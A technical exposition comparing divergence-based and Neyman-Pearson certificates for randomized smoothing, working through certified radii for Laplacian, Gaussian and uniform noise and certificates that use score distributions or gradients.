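*Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) obtains the same expression by letting the order of the Rényi divergence fall to 1, and notes that it is close to ½(r/b)² for small shifts. For large shifts it is close to r/b − 1, which is one less than the largest possible log-ratio. *Task-aware Kernel Stein certificates for Rényi differential privacy* (2026) shows that every Rényi divergence between two Laplacian distributions of the same scale is the same in both directions and depends only on r/b.

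An attacker can also spread the shift over many values. The noise on different values is independent, so the likelihood ratios multiply, their logarithms add, and the divergence is a sum over the input values. *Private Minimum Hellinger Distance Estimation via Hellinger Distance Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the sum explicitly. Writing h(a) = a + exp(−a) − 1, it is

KL = h(|δ_1|/b) + … + h(|δ_d|/b).

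The worst case is still a shift in one coordinate. The function h is convex, because its second derivative is exp(−a), and h(0) = 0, so h(θa) ≤ θh(a) for any fraction θ between 0 and 1. If the attacker splits a total shift of r into fractions θ_1, …, θ_d, the divergence is at most (θ_1 + … + θ_d)·h(r/b) = h(r/b), the value for shifting a single coordinate by r. Smaller total shifts are no worse, because h increases with a. The certificate can therefore use D = r/b + exp(−r/b) − 1 for the whole l_1 ball of radius r, in any dimension.

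Spreading the shift over more values makes the divergence much smaller. A total shift of size b gives a divergence of 0.368 if it is all in one value, 0.213 if split equally between two, and 0.048 if split equally between ten.

The same reasoning covers the Rényi divergences. For d-dimensional Laplacian noise, *Capacity Bounded Differential Privacy* (2019) derives the divergence as a sum over coordinates, where each term is the logarithm of a weighted sum of two exponentials. Each term is convex in the shift and zero when the shift is zero, so for every order above 1 the largest divergence again comes from changing one value. This justifies using the one-value formula in the certificate of Li and colleagues.

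Combining the divergence with the KL limit gives the certificate. With p for the top-class probability and p_B = 1 − p, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change as long as

r/b + exp(−r/b) − 1 < −½ log(4p(1 − p)).

No elementary formula gives r, but the left side increases with r, so bisection finds the radius in a few steps. The table uses b = 1.

| Top-class probability p | Largest permitted KL | KL radius | Tight radius |
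|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.144 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.614 | 2.54 | 3.91 |
| 0.999 | 2.761 | 3.74 | 6.21 |

A single case can also be checked directly in the dual. For p = 0.9 and a shift of size b, D is 0.368. Setting μ = 1 and κ = 1.5 gives

1.5 − 0.368 − 0.9 exp(−0.5) − 0.1 exp(1.5) = 0.138.

This is positive, so no l_1 shift of size b can change the answer. The best possible pair would give 0.139, so these round numbers are nearly optimal.

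The KL radius is smaller than the tight one because the enclosing set contains distributions that are not shifted Laplacians. At p = 0.9 and the KL radius of 1.21, the distribution that produces a tie makes every noisy input in class B five times as likely, but a Laplacian shift of 1.21 can't make any point more than exp(1.21), or 3.4, times as likely. The KL divergence keeps only the average of the log-ratio, so it loses the upper bound on the ratio at each point, which the tight certificate relies on.

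Hayes's KL certificate was slightly weaker than PixelDP's, but the KL radius here is larger than PixelDP's when p_B = 1 − p_A. At p_A = 0.9, for example, it is 1.21 and PixelDP's is 1.10. The KL radius can be smaller when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. With p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, it is 0.50 and PixelDP's is 0.69.

### What the method needs from the noise

Changing the noise distribution changes only the divergence D. For Gaussian noise, a shift δ causes a KL divergence of ‖δ‖²/(2σ²), where ‖δ‖ is the l_2 norm. At p = 0.9 the limit on the divergence is still 0.511, so the certified l_2 radius is 1.01σ, compared with the tight radius of 1.28σ.

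The KL divergence gives no robustness certificate for uniform noise. Any shift moves some of the noisy inputs to places the original noise never reaches, where the likelihood ratio is infinite. Under the standard convention, given by Reid and Williamson (2009) in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, each such region contributes its probability under Q multiplied by the slope of f at very large u. For KL, f(u) = u log u, and its slope grows without limit, so the divergence is infinite for every shift, however small.

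Total variation has a slope of only ½ there, so it stays finite. For uniform noise between −λ and λ, its value is the fraction of the old cube that the shift uncovers, which is at most r/(2λ). In the minimising step, the worst use of a total variation D is to move a share D of the votes from A to B, which lowers the mean score by 2D. The certificate holds as long as 2D is less than p_A − p_B, which means

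r < λ(p_A − p_B).

With p_B = 1 − p, this equals λ(2p − 1), the tight radius for uniform noise. How well a divergence works depends on the noise.

Yang and colleagues accept that the minimising step is a straightforward convex problem but object that the enclosing step must be done by hand for every pair of noise and divergence. They point out that Dvijotham and colleagues could do the enclosing step only when the noise matched the attack, with density proportional to exp(−‖u‖_p) against l_p perturbations, whereas the method of Yang and colleagues also covers Laplacian noise against l_infinity perturbations.

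For Laplacian noise and KL, though, the l_infinity case is simple to derive. If the attacker can change every value by up to r, the sum is largest when all d values change by the full r, so D = d·h(r/b). For an ImageNet image with b = 1 and p = 0.99, this certifies an l_infinity radius of 0.0046, compared with about 0.0060 from Yang and colleagues' formula. Both radii cover a change of one intensity step in every value, although p = 0.99 would be hard to reach with noise this wide.

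The calculation is short because independent noise makes the divergence a sum over input values. The objection is stronger for noise whose values depend on each other, such as the cubic noise with density proportional to exp(−‖u‖_∞/λ). The divergence then does not split into a sum, and the framework can certify robustness only after someone finds the worst shift or proves a bound that holds for all shifts.

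## Which divergence gives the largest certified radius?

The best divergence depends on the noise. Total variation gives the tight l_1 radius for uniform noise, and the Rényi divergence of infinite order gives it for Laplacian noise if the certificate uses only the top-class probability p. For Gaussian noise, none of the familiar divergences gives the tight l_2 radius. The hockey-stick divergences, which have one member for each threshold on the likelihood ratio, give the tight radius for all three kinds of noise when a certificate uses the whole family.

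### Five divergences under Gaussian noise

Hayes compared divergences using the method of Li and colleagues. This method sets the smallest divergence at which the winning class can change equal to the divergence that a shift of l_2 length r causes, then solves for r. The Bhattacharyya distance in the table is −log of the sum of √(pq) over all outcomes, and the squared Hellinger divergence here includes an extra factor of ½.

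| Divergence | Smallest value at which the winner can change | Value for a Gaussian shift of length r |
|---|---|---|
| KL | −log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) | r²/(2σ²) |
| Squared Hellinger | 1 − √(1 − ½(√p_A − √p_B)²) | 1 − exp(−r²/(8σ²)) |
| Bhattacharyya | −½ log(1 − ½(√p_A − √p_B)²) | r²/(8σ²) |
| Chi-squared | (p_A − p_B)²/(p_A + p_B − (p_A − p_B)²) | exp(r²/σ²) − 1 |
| Total variation | ½(p_A − p_B) | 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1 |

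With σ = 1 and p_B = 1 − p, these give the following radii. The Rényi column uses the best order for each p, as Li and colleagues do, and the last column shows the tight radius of Cohen and colleagues.

| Top-class probability p | Total variation | Hellinger or Bhattacharyya | KL or chi-squared | Best Rényi order | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
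| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.80 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 2.35 | 2.58 | 3.09 |

These radii differ from Hayes's formulas in two places. Hayes's table gives the KL divergence between the two Gaussians as r²/σ², which is twice its true value and makes the KL radius too small by a factor of √2. The expression is correct for noise of variance σ²/2, which the same paper uses later, so the error may have come from there. Hayes also gives the total variation radius as 2σΦ⁻¹(½ + ½(p_A − p_B)), which can't be valid because for two classes it is exactly twice the tight radius. The correct total variation radius is 2σΦ⁻¹(½ + ¼(p_A − p_B)).

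The KL error changes the ranking that Hayes proved for two classes, which puts the best Rényi order first, then chi-squared, then Hellinger and Bhattacharyya together, then KL, and last the privacy bound of PixelDP. It places Hellinger above KL for every p below 0.998, where the two curves cross if the KL radius is too small by a factor of √2. With the correct value, KL and chi-squared tie at σ√(−log(4p(1 − p))), and both give a larger radius than Hellinger at every p between ½ and 1. With s = 2√(p(1 − p)), the squared KL radius is −2σ² log s and the squared Hellinger radius is −4σ² log((1 + s)/2). The KL radius is larger because the average of 1 and s exceeds √s. When other classes also receive votes, KL is slightly ahead of chi-squared. For example, with p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.2, the KL radius is 0.476 and the chi-squared radius is 0.472.

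The rest of the ranking stands. PixelDP's Gaussian certificate reaches only about 0.39 at p = 0.9, well below all the others.

All of these divergences except total variation belong to the Rényi family. Hellinger and Bhattacharyya correspond to order ½, KL to order 1 and chi-squared to order 2, so the best Rényi order always certifies a radius at least as large as any of them does. The best order is about 1.45 at p = 0.9 and 1.4 at p = 0.99. But even the best order certifies only about 80% of the tight radius at p = 0.9, and every order certifies about 80% as p approaches one half.

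### Why total variation is good only for close votes

Total variation gives a much larger certified radius when the vote is close. For a given shift, it equals the largest share of votes any classifier could lose. Under Gaussian noise, the classifier that loses the most has a flat boundary halfway between the old and new centres. When p is just above one half, the worst classifier consistent with p has its boundary in almost the same place, so total variation gives nearly the exact radius.

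When p is close to 1, the two classifiers are very different. At p = 0.999 the worst consistent classifier has its boundary 3.09σ from x, and a shift of length σ lowers its probability of returning A only from 0.999 to 0.982. The total variation bound still allows a drop of 0.383, which is the drop for a classifier with its boundary midway between the centres. At a shift of 1.35σ the drop for such a classifier reaches 0.5, so total variation can't certify any larger radius, even for p = 1. Hellinger has a similar cap at 1.67σ, while KL and chi-squared have none.

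### Hockey-stick divergences

A hockey-stick divergence has a threshold g and uses the function f(u) = max(u − g, 0). The graph is flat up to g and then rises in a straight line, hence the name. The divergence, written D_g, is the total amount by which Q exceeds g times P, over the points where it does. Total variation is the case g = 1. For g below 1, subtracting the constant 1 − g makes the divergence zero when P and Q are the same.

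In the three-region example, P has probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and Q has 40%, 30% and 30%. At g = 1, Q exceeds g times P in the last two regions, by 0.1 and 0.2, so D_1 is 0.3. At g = 1.5, Q exceeds g times P only in the last region, so D_1.5 is 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. At g = 3, Q doesn't exceed g times P in any region, so the divergence is zero.

Each threshold of 1 or more gives a limit on the error probability. For any set S of noisy inputs, Q(S) − g·P(S) is at most D_g, because D_g already counts every point where Q exceeds g·P and none where it falls short. Take S to be the inputs on which the base classifier does not return A. It has probability 1 − p under P, so after the shift

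error probability ≤ g(1 − p) + D_g.

For p = 0.8 in the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 at g = 1, 0.45 at g = 1.5 and 0.5 at g = 2. The smallest of these leaves A with 55% of the vote, matching the Neyman-Pearson result for the same numbers.

The agreement holds in general. The Neyman-Pearson classifier errs where the likelihood ratio is largest, down to some cut-off. If g equals that cut-off, the classifier errs at every point where Q exceeds g·P, and otherwise only at points where the two are equal. The inequality then becomes an equality, so the smallest bound over all thresholds is the error probability of a real classifier, and no method that knows only p can improve on it. Yang and colleagues report that Dvijotham and colleagues proved this result for their framework.

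The theorem requires a single shift to be the worst for every threshold at once, a condition Zhang and colleagues state in their own setting. Otherwise the limits at different thresholds come from different shifts, and together they can be looser than those from any single shift. The condition holds for Gaussian noise against l_2 attacks and for Laplacian noise against l_1 attacks.

For a given p, a single well-chosen threshold is enough in practice. For uniform noise it is g = 1, which is why total variation gives the tight radius there. For Gaussian noise it is exp(R²/(2σ²)), where R is the tight radius. At p = 0.9 this threshold is 2.27, and nearby thresholds give almost the same radius. With σ = 1, the certified radius is 1.05 for g = 1, 1.22 for g = 1.5, 1.28 for g = 2 and 1.11 for g = 4. The best threshold changes with p, so certifying many images requires many thresholds.

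### Other divergences as sums of hockey sticks

Any convex function is a weighted combination of hockey sticks, plus a straight line that contributes nothing to the divergence. The weight at threshold g is the second derivative f″(g), which measures how sharply f bends there. Averaging over P gives

D_f(Q‖P) = ∫ f″(g) D_g dg, with g running from 0 to infinity.

This is the integral representation of f-divergences. KL has weight 1/g and chi-squared has the constant weight 2, while total variation has all its weight at g = 1, where the graph of its f has a corner.

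A limit on KL therefore limits only a weighted total of the divergences D_g. A distribution in the enclosing set can have a larger D_g than the true shifted noise at one threshold g if it has smaller values at others. For example, with Laplacian noise, b = 1 and p = 0.9, a shift equal to the KL radius gives D_4 = 0, while the distribution that produces the tie has D_4 = 0.1. A limit on D_4 would exclude that distribution, but the KL limit does not.

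*Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* treats hockey-stick divergences as a special case of statistical information, which is the amount by which seeing the data lowers the risk of a wrong guess between two distributions. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to come from x or from x + δ. A guess made without seeing the image is wrong half the time. With Laplacian noise of scale 1 and one value shifted by 1, total variation is 0.393, and the best guess after seeing the image is wrong 30% of the time. The threshold g sets the odds between the two sources before the image is seen.

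### The Laplacian case step by step

For Laplacian noise, the calculation is simple enough to do at every threshold. Suppose the noise scale is b = 1 and the attacker raises one input value by r. Write the threshold as g = exp(t), with t between −r and r, and let z be the noisy value minus the original value.

1. Between 0 and r the likelihood ratio is exp(2z − r), so it exceeds exp(t) when z is above (r + t)/2.
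2. The shifted noise lands there with probability 1 − ½ exp((t − r)/2).
3. The original noise lands there with probability ½ exp(−(r + t)/2). Multiplying by the threshold exp(t) gives ½ exp((t − r)/2).
4. The difference between the last two quantities is the excess of Q over g·P, which is

1 − exp((t − r)/2).

At t = 0 this is the total variation, 1 − exp(−r/2). It reaches zero at t = r and stays zero for larger t, because the perturbation makes no point more than exp(r) times as likely.

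As a check, we can use the integral representation to recover the KL divergence of the previous section from these values. Thresholds from 1 to exp(r) contribute r − 2 + 2 exp(−r/2). Thresholds from exp(−r) to 1 contribute 1 + exp(−r) − 2 exp(−r/2), after subtracting 1 − g from the value at each threshold g. The sum is r + exp(−r) − 1, which matches the KL divergence.

The bound on the error probability after the shift is now

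(1 − p) exp(t) + 1 − exp((t − r)/2).

For p = 0.9 and r = 1, it is 0.493 at t = 0, 0.386 at t = 0.5 and 0.272 at t = 1. To find the minimum in general, write y for exp(t/2). The bound becomes a quadratic,

(1 − p)y² − exp(−r/2)·y + 1,

which is smallest at y = exp(−r/2)/(2(1 − p)). But y cannot usefully exceed exp(r/2), the value at which the divergence reaches zero, so there are two cases.

If r is at most −log(2(1 − p)), the quadratic is still decreasing at the end of the range, so the best choice is t = r. The divergence term is zero there, and the error probability is at most exp(r)(1 − p). Class A therefore keeps a probability of at least 1 − exp(r)(1 − p).

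If r is larger, the minimum lies inside the range and the probability of class A is at least exp(−r)/(4(1 − p)). For p = 0.9 and r = 2, the best t is 1.22 and the error probability is at most 0.662, so the probability of class A is at least 0.338.

These are the two cases of Zhang and colleagues' formula. In the smaller range of r, the error probability stays below one half until r reaches −log(2(1 − p)). In the larger range, A's share never rises above one half. The certified radius is therefore −log(2(1 − p)), or −b log(2(1 − p)) for noise of scale b. This is the tight radius of Teng and colleagues.

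The calculation assumed that the attacker changes one value. Spreading the same total change over several values can't raise the error probability e any further, because e grows by at most the smaller of e and 1 − e per unit of l_1 distance, whichever values the attacker changes. Starting at e = 1 − p and growing at that maximum rate reproduces both cases.

### The same bound by varying the classifier

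Dvijotham and colleagues fix the votes and search over distributions. Zhang and colleagues fix the noise and search over classifiers with the observed average p. They enforce the average with a multiplier λ and swap the order of minimising and maximising. The probability of A after the attack is then at least the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of

λp − (the largest total amount, over all permitted shifts, by which λP exceeds Q).

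They read the first term as accuracy and the second as robustness, with λ balancing the two. On this reading, good noise keeps the noisy copies close enough to x for p to be high but has a long enough tail to keep the second term small.

The bracketed quantity is a hockey-stick divergence seen from the other side. The amount by which λP exceeds Q equals λ − 1 plus the amount by which Q exceeds λP, because the difference between the two amounts is the total probability of λP minus that of Q. Substituting this turns the expression into

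1 − (λ(1 − p) + D_λ),

where D_λ, without the adjustment for thresholds below 1, is the largest such excess over all permitted shifts. This is one minus the hockey-stick bound with λ as the threshold. The two methods therefore give the same certificate. In a review that NeurIPS (2020) published, a referee asked Zhang and colleagues for much more discussion of how their framework resembles that of Dvijotham and colleagues.

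Searching over classifiers gives the exact worst case directly, with no enclosing set to choose. The framework of Dvijotham and colleagues makes it easier to give up some tightness for simplicity, since it works with any divergence that has a known bound.

### Laplacian radii compared

The next table gives certified l_1 radii for Laplacian noise with b = 1 and p_B = 1 − p. The radius for total variation is −2 log(1.5 − p).

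| Top-class probability p | Total variation | KL, bounded by r/b | Exact KL | Rényi, order 2 | Rényi, order 10 | Rényi, infinite order (tight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.61 | 2.54 | 3.63 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| 0.999 | 1.38 | 2.76 | 3.74 | 5.93 | 6.21 | 6.21 |

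The third column is Hayes's l_1 certificate. Hayes gives the KL divergence between two Laplacian distributions as r/b, which is always larger than the exact value. The certificate is therefore valid, but it loses most of the radius when the vote is close, because the exact divergence for a small shift is far below r/b.

This also explains why Hayes found KL weaker than PixelDP even though the exact KL radius is larger. For two classes, Hayes's radius is smaller than PixelDP's by b log(2p), which is at most 0.69b. The experiments used b = 0.25, so the gap was at most 0.17, and Hayes's curve was slightly lower on the plots.

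The order that gives the largest certified radius is between 1 and 2 for Gaussian noise and infinity for Laplacian noise. With Gaussian noise, the divergence grows in proportion to the order, which outweighs the benefit of a high order. With Laplacian noise, the divergence never exceeds r/b, however high the order.

A measure designed around Gaussian noise therefore does badly with Laplacian noise. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* divides each Rényi divergence by its order and takes the maximum over all orders. Taking the maximum loses nothing under Gaussian noise, since the ratio is the same at every order. Under Laplacian noise with p = 0.9, the measure certifies a radius of about 1.24, barely more than KL does, because the low orders determine the maximum.

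### Is the framework too loose in practice?

Yang and colleagues accept that the framework matches Neyman-Pearson when it uses every hockey-stick divergence, but consider this infeasible in practice. They describe its radii as too loose for any noise except Gaussian. As evidence, they report that their Laplacian baseline, which uses the tight formula, certifies more than Dvijotham and colleagues did with Laplacian noise and networks trained in the same way.

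Dvijotham and colleagues used Hockey-Stick divergences only with Gaussian noise because, as quoted by Yang and colleagues, "Hockey-Stick divergences are harder to estimate in general". For other noise they preferred KL and Rényi divergences, which are easier to compute for many distributions. Their Laplacian certificates must therefore rest on one or both of these.

KL and Rényi divergences are easier to compute because, with independent noise, they are sums over the input values. Computing a hockey-stick divergence requires the whole distribution of the likelihood ratio, which is a product of 3,072 random factors if the attacker shifts every value of a CIFAR-10 image. This difference matters even more in complicated settings. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), for example, uses the same dual problem with noise on both a network's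 weights and its inputs.

This difficulty disappears for Laplacian noise against l_1 attacks, though, because the worst shift changes one value and every hockey-stick divergence has the short formula derived above. The Rényi divergences alone are also nearly enough, since order 10 certifies at least 98% of the tight radius in every row of the table. If the published Laplacian radii were much smaller than the tight ones, the cause was probably using KL or low Rényi orders, and a higher order would have removed most of the gap.

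The criticism is stronger when p_A and p_B are estimated separately. With b = 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.01, the Rényi divergence of infinite order certifies a radius of 2.21, and the best finite order (about 1.8) certifies 2.45. The hockey-stick family reaches the tight radius of 2.76.

When the noise and the attack do not match, Yang and colleagues use a direct calculation instead of an enclosing set. Their level set method divides the space into surfaces of equal noise density, measures the part of each surface where the likelihood ratio is above a threshold, and adds up the results to get the worst classifier's error probability before and after the shift. A binary search finds the threshold at which the error probability after the shift is one half. Repeating this for many radii gives a table for looking up the radius for any p.

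The method is as tight as Neyman-Pearson but works only when the surfaces are simple shapes such as spheres or cubes. For other noise, the paper uses the growth-rate method behind its general l_1 theorem, which is exact for very small shifts but can be loose for larger ones. The paper compares the two methods on noise with density proportional to exp(−√d·‖u‖_2). The growth-rate radii are very slightly smaller in 2 and 4 dimensions and indistinguishable from the other method's in 32 and 1,024.

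## Does knowing more than the top-class probability enlarge the certificate?

Yes, but the extra information helps only some base classifiers and requires more samples or computation. The hockey-stick divergences give the largest radius certifiable from the top-class probability p alone, so a larger certificate requires more information about the classifier. Yang and colleagues proved how much certificates based on p alone can achieve.

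### The limit on label probabilities

Very wide noise makes every answer stable and every input look the same, so a limit on the radius has to require that the noise preserves some information. Yang and colleagues do this by defining useful smoothing. Their definition covers any rule that assigns a distribution of noisy inputs to each input x, even one whose shape varies with x. It uses three numbers, ε, s and ℓ, and two conditions:

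- Robustness: if a base classifier returns a class with probability at least ½ + s around x, it returns that class with probability at least ½ around every input closer to x than ε.
- Accuracy: for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, there is some base classifier whose probability of returning a given class differs by at least ℓ between them.

The accuracy condition is weak because it allows any base classifier, however artificial. If ℓ shrinks towards zero, no statistical test can distinguish the two noisy inputs, so no classifier can either.

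The theorem says that when s/ℓ is below a fixed constant,

ε ≤ K (s/ℓ)^(1/4) / C,

where K is another fixed constant and C is the cotype-2 constant of the norm. To find C, take any list of vectors, give each a random sign and add them up. The average length of the sum is always at least the root of the summed squared lengths, divided by C. For l_2 the constant is √2, whatever the dimension. For l_infinity, take the d unit vectors along the axes. Every signed sum of them has length 1, but the root of the summed squares is √d, so C is at least √d.

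The cotype matters because smoothing maps each input to a distribution, and the two conditions require this map to keep nearby inputs close in total variation and distant inputs far apart. Distributions under total variation have a small cotype constant, so a norm with a large cotype constant can't be mapped into them without distortion. Roughly, if a change of 1 in any single value is detectable despite the noise, then a tiny change to all d values is about √d times as detectable as the same change to one value.

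The theorem therefore limits the radius to a constant for l_1 and l_2, and to order 1/√d for l_infinity. For an ImageNet image, 1/√d is 0.0026, which is less than one intensity step. The constants are unspecified, so the theorem gives only a rate, which can't be used as a threshold.

The limit is mild in the l_1 and l_2 cases. The constant is relative to the distance at which inputs must stay distinguishable, and two inputs at distance 1 with different answers could never both have radii above ½. The theorem mainly rules out radii that grow with the number of values in the input. This agrees with the experiments on uniform noise, where certified l_1 radii were of the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values.

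Gaussian noise matches the limit, up to constants, for l_p norms with p of 2 or more, but seems not to for l_1, although Yang and colleagues remark that it does for every l_p norm. A change of total size 1 spread evenly over d values has an l_2 length of only 1/√d, so Gaussian noise of fixed width makes it hard to detect when d is large. Laplacian noise does too, because the KL divergence falls to about 1/(2db²). Uniform noise with λ = ½ matches the limit for l_1. It certifies an l_1 radius of exactly s, and any change of l_1 size 1 moves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the cube outside its original position.

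Yang and colleagues prove the theorem for two classes, where a base classifier is a set of inputs and p is the probability of that set. The limit also applies to existing certificates, because they bound the top two classes separately. The proof leaves open whether an equally strong limit holds for certificates that use the full multi-class structure, so using that structure may be one way around the limit. The other is to collect more information about the base classifier.

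### The full-information setting

Dvijotham and colleagues call certification from p_A and p_B the information-limited setting. In their full-information setting, the certificate uses the whole distribution of the base classifier's scores under noise. Let the margin s(z) be the score of class A minus the score of class B on the noisy input z. It can now lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the smoothed classifier averages scores instead of counting votes. The dual problem keeps its two multipliers, but an average over all noisy inputs replaces its three terms:

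mean margin after the shift ≥ κ − μD − E_P[f*_μ(κ − s(z))].

For the KL divergence, the same steps as before reduce this to one condition. The answer cannot change as long as

D ≤ −log min_t E_P[exp(−t·s(z))],

where the minimum is over t ≥ 0. If the margin is always 1, 0 or −1, the condition becomes the earlier one in p_A and p_B, so full information adds nothing for a classifier that returns only labels.

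The condition does not change if every margin is multiplied by the same positive number, so making the scores uniformly less confident has no effect. The certificate grows when the classifier is less confident in its errors than in its correct answers. Suppose there are two classes, and the score for A is 0.95 on 90% of noisy copies and 0.45 on the other 10%. The share of votes and the average score are both 0.9, so with Laplacian noise of scale 1, the KL certificate based on that number has an l_1 radius of 1.21. Using the margins, 0.9 and −0.1, the best t is 4.39 and the permitted divergence rises from 0.51 to 1.76, which increases the radius to 2.69. If the wrong answers were as confident as the right ones, the radius would stay at 1.21.

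Estimating the average from samples is harder than counting votes. In the example, exp(−t·s) could be as large as 81 for a margin of −1, and a sample can't rule out a few such inputs. With 100,000 samples, the estimated average is 0.17, but Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only this range, gives an upper bound of 0.65. This reduces the radius to 1.10, below the one from voting. An empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the measured variance, gives an upper bound of 0.19 and a radius of 2.57. t has to be chosen on a separate batch, because choosing it on the same samples would bias the estimate.

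According to Yang and colleagues, the full-information algorithm estimates many moments of the base classifier inside a convex optimisation and takes 100 times as long to run as certificates that use only p. Dvijotham and colleagues tested their framework on several image classification tasks and one audio task, against several classes of perturbation. They report improving on earlier methods in computation time or certified robustness, though not necessarily both in every experiment.

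### Certificates from the score distribution

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also uses the distribution of scores, but with a modified Neyman-Pearson lemma instead of a divergence. It certifies that the smoothed classifier's confidence stays above a chosen threshold within the radius, which is a stronger property than an unchanged answer. Confidence can be the average score of a class or the margin between two classes.

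A direct way to use the score's distribution is to bound the probability that the score exceeds each threshold c. The average score is the integral of this probability over c from 0 to 1. For each c, it is the probability that the noisy input falls in a particular set, so the tight bound for a single probability applies. Integrating these bounds gives the lowest possible average after the shift, because one arrangement of the scores can be the worst for every threshold at once.

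In the example above, the score exceeds c with probability 1 for c below 0.45 and with probability 0.9 for c between 0.45 and 0.95. If a shift reduces the second probability to q, the average is at least 0.45 + 0.5q, which stays above one half until q falls to 0.1. With Laplacian noise of scale 1, that happens at a shift of 3.22, twice the tight radius for p = 0.9. A single sample of 100,000 copies bounds the probabilities for all thresholds at once to within about 0.006, so this method avoids the large weights in the KL calculation.

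On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* found significantly larger certified radii with the score distribution than without it. Using Cohen and colleagues' networks at σ = 0.25, the paper also found very little correlation between the ordinary certified radius and confidence. Some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and small radii, and many ImageNet images had low scores and large radii. A large radius means that noise rarely changes the label, but the network may still give that label a low score every time.

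### Which way the errors lie

Even when the base classifier returns only labels, the certifier can estimate more than the top-class probability, because the noise added to each copy is known. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) uses the labels and the noise to estimate the gradient of p, which gives the direction in which the vote share rises fastest and how fast it rises.

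For Gaussian noise the steepest gradient that any classifier with a given p can have is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density. Only the half-space classifier, the worst case in the proof of Cohen and colleagues, reaches it. A smaller measured gradient therefore rules out the half-space. The new worst case returns A in a slab between two parallel planes. Measured from x in units of σ, the planes lie at w₂ and w₁, and their positions have to match both p and the length G of the gradient:

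Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p and φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σG.

The certified l_2 radius is σr, where r solves Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = ½.

In l_1 the gain can be larger, because the most damaging l_1 attack changes a single input value and so cannot point exactly along the gradient. The certified region is convex, so it is enough to check the corners of the l_1 ball, and the worst corner lies along the largest component of the gradient. A steep gradient also helps in l_1. If G is as large as p allows, the classifier must be a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the gradient. If that gradient is spread evenly over 100 input values, the l_1 radius is ten times the l_2 radius.

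Mohapatra and colleagues calculate certificates only for Gaussian noise, but the Laplacian version is simpler. For one input value, let e₊ be the probability that the noise on it is positive and the base classifier errs, and e₋ the probability that the noise is negative and the classifier errs. Together they make up 1 − p, and their difference is b times the slope of p along that value. When the attacker raises the value by r, the likelihood ratio is exp(−r/b) wherever the noise was negative and at most exp(r/b) wherever it was positive. The error probability after the shift is therefore at most

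e₊ exp(r/b) + e₋ exp(−r/b).

If all the errors are on the positive side, setting the bound on the error probability after the shift to one half gives the tight radius, −b log(2(1 − p)). If the errors are split evenly, the radius is b·arccosh(1/(2(1 − p))), which at p = 0.9 is 2.29b instead of 1.61b. To certify the whole l_1 ball, the certifier uses the largest one-sided error probability found for any input value. Spreading the shift over several values does not raise the bound above this worst case, because the bound is a weighted average of exponentials, which are convex.

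The table compares these certificates for σ = 1 and b = 1. The slope is the gradient's length for Gaussian noise and its largest component for Laplacian noise.

| Top-class probability p | Gaussian l_2, p alone | slope half the maximum | slope zero | Laplacian l_1, p alone | slope half the maximum | slope zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.32 |
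| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.61 | 1.89 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.43 | 2.58 | 3.91 | 4.20 | 4.61 |

The relative gain is largest for close votes, as Mohapatra and colleagues also observe. For Laplacian noise at p = 0.9, an even split raises the radius to 1.62 times the noise's standard deviation. Uniform noise certifies a radius of 1.39 times its standard deviation at the same p, and extra counting helps it less because the votes carry no information about inputs that only the shifted cube reaches.

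### Estimating a gradient from votes

Accurately estimating every component of a Gaussian gradient requires a number of samples proportional to the number of input values. Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that this takes 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. But the l_1 and l_2 certificates need only the gradient's length and largest component.

The gradient's length is hard to estimate from one batch, because squaring and adding the random errors in thousands of components makes the gradient look longer than it is. Mohapatra and colleagues instead take the inner product of two estimates from separate batches, whose independent errors tend to cancel. The number of samples needed then grows with √d, and for the largest component it grows only with log d. The l_infinity certificate uses the sum of the absolute components, which still requires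 a number of samples proportional to d. In the main experiments they therefore kept the usual l_infinity radius, the l_2 radius divided by √d.

They reused Cohen and colleagues' networks at four noise levels, with 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. Certified accuracy improved only marginally in l_2, but much more in l_1 and against l_2 attacks restricted to the image's red channel. An l_infinity test on CIFAR-10 with 4 million samples gave a small gain, but the resulting radius still exceeds the best possible l_infinity radius from p alone. The small l_2 gain suggests that real smoothed networks look nearly like half-spaces along their steepest direction, though imprecise gradient estimates may also have contributed.

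The improved l_1 results were still below those of uniform noise. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that their method is the best choice when one classifier must withstand several kinds of attack, because uniform noise does poorly against l_2 perturbations.

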